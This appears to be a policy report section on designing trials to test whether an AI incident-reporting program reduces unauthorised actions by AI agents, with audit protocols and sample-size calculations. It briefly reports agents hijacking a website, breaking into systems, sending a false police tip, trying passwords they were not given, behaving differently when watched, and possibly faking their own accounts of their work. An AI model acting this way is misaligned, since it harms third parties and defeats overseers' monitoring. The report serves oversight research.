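| Design | Comparison used | Main threat | Data needed | Frontier developers | Companies that deploy agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after | The same companies earlier | The other measures of autumn 2026 | Incident rates from before the start | Easy but almost uninformative | Easy but almost uninformative |
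| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend, projected forward | New models that break the trend | Several years of monthly rates | Poor, since few models last that long | Poor for the same reason |
| Difference-in-differences | Companies outside the program | Safer companies volunteer, and model updates reach both groups | The same audit inside and outside the program | Poor, because there are few outsiders | Fair |
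| Random waves | Companies still waiting to join | Lessons leak to waiting companies | An audited sample from every company, starting before launch | Poor, because there are too few | Good |
| Randomised alerts | Hazards whose alerts go out later | One fix may cover several hazards | A test for each hazard | Good | Good |
| Tracing reports to fixes | A judgement about each hazard | People publicise the successes | Dated reports, decisions and fixes | Good | Fair, if the companies keep records |

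Choosing a good outcome measure matters more than choosing between the options in the middle rows of the table, because all of them fail if safety is measured by the program's own reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of aircraft collisions with wildlife were being reported to the FAA. No comparable figure is available for AI incidents, and any new program should aim to produce one.

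Reports would also be hard to count consistently. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they differ widely in what they cover and how they classify it. The paper's own tool prepares one report for all the developers and databases that a flaw affects. That would save a lot of work, but it could also put the same flaw into many separate counts.

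### A trial among companies that deploy agents

Suppose SAFE, or a similar program, is ready to accept companies that deploy AI agents. The trial would test whether offering them the program reduces the rate at which their agents do things nobody authorised. All numbers in this protocol are illustrative.

1. **Recruit 60 companies.** Each agrees to join the program on whatever date a lottery gives it, and to let outside auditors read a sample of its agents' sessions. A session is one agent's work on one task, from start to finish.
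2. **Freeze the definition.** The federal guidance offers a starting point. NIST, NSA and CISA count an event as a control incident if an agent does something "significant" that nobody told it to do and that breaches its operator's limits. "Significant" leaves too much room for judgement, so the auditors write a manual with worked examples and do not change it until the trial ends.
3. **Measure before the launch.** For the first quarter, no company has the program, but the audits are already running.
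4. **Draw lots.** The companies form four waves of 15, and one wave joins at the start of each later quarter. By the fifth quarter, all 60 have the program.
5. **Sample at random.** Each quarter, the auditors draw 1,000 sessions from every company, whether or not anyone reported a problem. They draw only from the first two months, which leaves the third for the next wave to set up its reporting.
6. **Read the sessions blind.** Auditors who have no role in the program classify them in random order, with the dates and company names hidden.
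7. **Register the analysis.** Before the first wave joins, the evaluators publish the main outcome, the statistical model and the rule for dealing with companies that start late or drop out.

The manual needs rules for some awkward cases. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the federal guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so the auditors record them separately. If an agent breaks into a real system because it believes the system is a simulation, the incident counts. The SAFE draft takes the same approach, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". The manual should also specify whether the same mistake made by one misconfigured agent in 200 sessions counts as one incident or 200.

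Freezing the definition also protects the trial from companies' changing opinions about what counts as an incident. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. But when its agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, it saw that as more of a research finding, according to The Next Web, and the public learned of it only months later.

### How many sessions do the auditors need?

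Suppose that one session in 1,000 contains an incident, and that the program halves this rate. As in the earlier calculation for accidents, detecting the change would take about 68 incidents, 45 without the program and 23 with it. A plain comparison of two groups would therefore need about 90,000 sessions, half without the program and half with it.

The trial needs more because companies join in waves, and the analysis has to allow for differences between quarters and between waves. There are 20 combinations of wave and quarter, ten with the program (scored 1) and ten without it (scored 0). The scores have a total squared deviation from their average of 20 × ¼ = 5. Differences between quarters account for 2.5 of that, and differences between waves account for 1. Only 1.5 out of 5, or 30 percent, is left for estimating the effect of the program, so the number of sessions rises to about

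90,000 / 0.30 = 300,000

The auditors would review 1,000 sessions from each of 60 companies in each of five quarters. Half of the sessions would come from companies that have the program at the time, so the auditors should find about 150 incidents in sessions without the program and 75 in sessions with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the incident rate with the program divided by the rate without it would run from about 0.31 to 0.82. That would be good evidence of a benefit but only a rough estimate of its size.

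This assumes that each company's risk stays steady apart from the program and the general trend. If each company's rate also varied by about half from quarter to quarter for reasons specific to that company, the chance of detecting the effect would fall from about 80 to about 70 percent. Recruiting more companies would help, but reading more sessions at the same 60 companies would not help much. If the auditors spotted only 80 percent of incidents, they would need to read 375,000 sessions to find the same number.

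The sample is far too small for disasters. An event that occurs in one session in 100,000 would need 30 million sessions.

### Agent-hours and model versions

The auditors should record how long each sampled session lasted and report incidents per 1,000 agent-hours. Suppose sessions average half an hour and there is one incident per 1,000 sessions, or two per 1,000 agent-hours. If agents later take on longer jobs, so that sessions average an hour, and the risk per hour stays the same, the rate per session will double but the rate per agent-hour won't change.

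They should also record which model ran each session. Here two models keep exactly the same rates, while companies switch from one to the other:

| Incidents per 1,000 agent-hours | Older model | Newer model | Share of hours on newer model | All hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 3.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Last quarter | 3.0 | 1.0 | 80% | 1.4 |

The overall rate falls by 46 percent, even though neither model has improved and no company has fixed anything. The lottery removes most of this error because the waiting companies are also switching models. Results for each model version can show whether any difference remains.

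Evaluators should still ignore model versions in the main analysis, state this in the registered plan, and treat results by version as secondary. If the program leads a company to drop an unsafe model sooner, the switch is part of the program's benefit, just as new training is when an airline introduces it in response to its pilots' reports.

The auditors can use the same sample to estimate the program's capture probability with almost no extra work. In the last quarter, all 60 companies have the program, and the auditors should find about 30 incidents in 60,000 sessions. If the program has reports of 12 of them, its capture probability is about 40 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. The auditors can match incidents to reports by session number, without revealing who sent a report or what it contained.

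### Is the trial worth the trouble?

At five minutes a session, reading 300,000 sessions would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about a dozen people. If software did a first pass and flagged 2 percent of sessions for people to read, the reading would take 500 hours. The auditors would also have to know how many incidents the software missed. To find out, they could plant a few hundred known incidents among the sessions and count how many the software flagged. This would work better than checking unflagged sessions at random, because if the software missed one incident in every 5,000 sessions, reading 6,000 unflagged sessions would probably turn up only one or two. Evaluators can also reduce the reading by choosing a more common outcome. For an event that happens in one session in 100, such as an agent trying a password that it was not given, they need only 30,000 sessions.

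Companies may refuse to let outsiders read sessions full of customers' data and trade secrets. Auditors can protect the data by working on the company's own machines and taking away only the classifications and the hours, but the company would still face legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and who knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer. The SAFE draft has no formal legal protection for companies that report, although its organisers expect them to take part anyway. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but a session audit for a research trial would not count as an incident report. The audit probably needs some legal protection, because without it the companies that agree to take part may be the ones with the least to hide. The trial's results would still be valid for those companies but would be a poor guide to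 others.

The trial also takes 15 months, and by then most of the models in it will be obsolete. Its results could still be useful for years, because it tests whether collecting reports and acting on them makes companies safer, not how safe each model is. If the program cuts incidents by a similar proportion on each of several successive models, it will probably do so on the next one. It would also be useful to know if the benefit shrinks with each new model. A government that can't wait can start the program everywhere and randomise something smaller, such as which companies get help investigating their reports.

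As in any staged rollout, urgent warnings have to reach the companies still waiting to join, so the trial measures the value of joining the program rather than the value of its public alerts. To catch urgent problems in time, auditors should take a quick first look at each session soon after it ends and leave the blind reading for later.

Finally, the audits themselves may change the incident rate. Engineers who know that outsiders read the logs may restrict their agents more tightly. This should affect both sides of the comparison, because the auditors also audit the waiting companies, but it could leave the program with fewer incidents to prevent. The auditors can check for this effect by sampling logs from before the company heard about the trial and comparing their incident rate with the first quarter's.

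Agents might also behave better if they could tell that someone was watching. This is less of a problem for the audit than for staged safety tests, which a model may recognize as artificial. Auditors choose from ordinary sessions that have already finished, so nothing in a session can reveal whether it is in the sample. Auditors should not rely on an agent's own account of its work, however. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to route agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway, whose logs would be much harder for an agent to fake.

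### What a system for frontier developers alone could still learn

A program limited to a few frontier developers is unlikely to produce a convincing estimate of how many incidents it prevented, but evaluators can still answer some narrower questions well.

One measure is how quickly developers notice what their models have done. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If every report gave the dates when the incident happened, when the developer found it and when they reported it, the program could see whether these delays were shrinking. It would have to wait before judging recent months. Last month's incidents are in the data only if somebody found them within a month, so recent delays always look short. The simplest remedy is to compare the share of incidents found within,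 say, 60 days, using an audit of old logs.

The program could also record who found each incident first. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim did. If outside organisations discovered ten incidents in a year and the developer's own monitoring had already found six of them, the developer's capture probability for that kind of incident would be about 60 percent. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but this method doesn't require anyone to read a million sessions. Incidents that affect outsiders are probably easier to notice than those that stay inside a developer's systems, so the figure should not be applied to internal incidents.

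Frontier developers can also join an experiment that randomises hazards instead of companies. Suppose their reports reveal 24 minor hazards, such as a test environment that leaves old passwords where agents can find them. Engineers write a test for each one. A lottery picks 12 hazards for immediate alerts, and alerts for the other 12 go out three months later. Just before the second batch goes out, the engineers run each test at every developer except the one that reported that hazard. If developers pass 70 percent of the tests for first-batch hazards and 45 percent of the others, the alerts are probably leading to fixes.

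There are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 hazards out of 24, so a significance test can be meaningful even with few developers. SAFE's organisers already envisage publishing reusable tests. The lottery would have to exclude serious hazards, because everyone should hear about those at once. Hazards that share the same fix should go into the same batch. The experiment would show whether developers fix the hazards they hear about, but several further steps would be needed to show that fewer people get hurt.

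Tracing is the best option for serious incidents. The SAFE draft asks for an update on fixes within 90 days, and GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix failures and that someone check whether they carry out those plans. An evaluator could take every serious report, establish whether the developer already knew about the weakness, and repeat the original attack after the fix. Evaluators need access to do this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, they could look at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had fixed the problem, which an evaluator would want to know.

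None of this covers incidents that frontier developers can't see. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer has no logs. Matias and Zhang argue for reporting along the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI.

New York could make later evaluations much easier by requiring developers to report agent-hours for each model version and to keep a random sample of sessions. Its oversight office can write additional reporting rules of this kind. GovAI has recommended specifying which data developers must preserve. Such a rule could provide a baseline from before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if developers still have their 2026 logs when the rule is issued.
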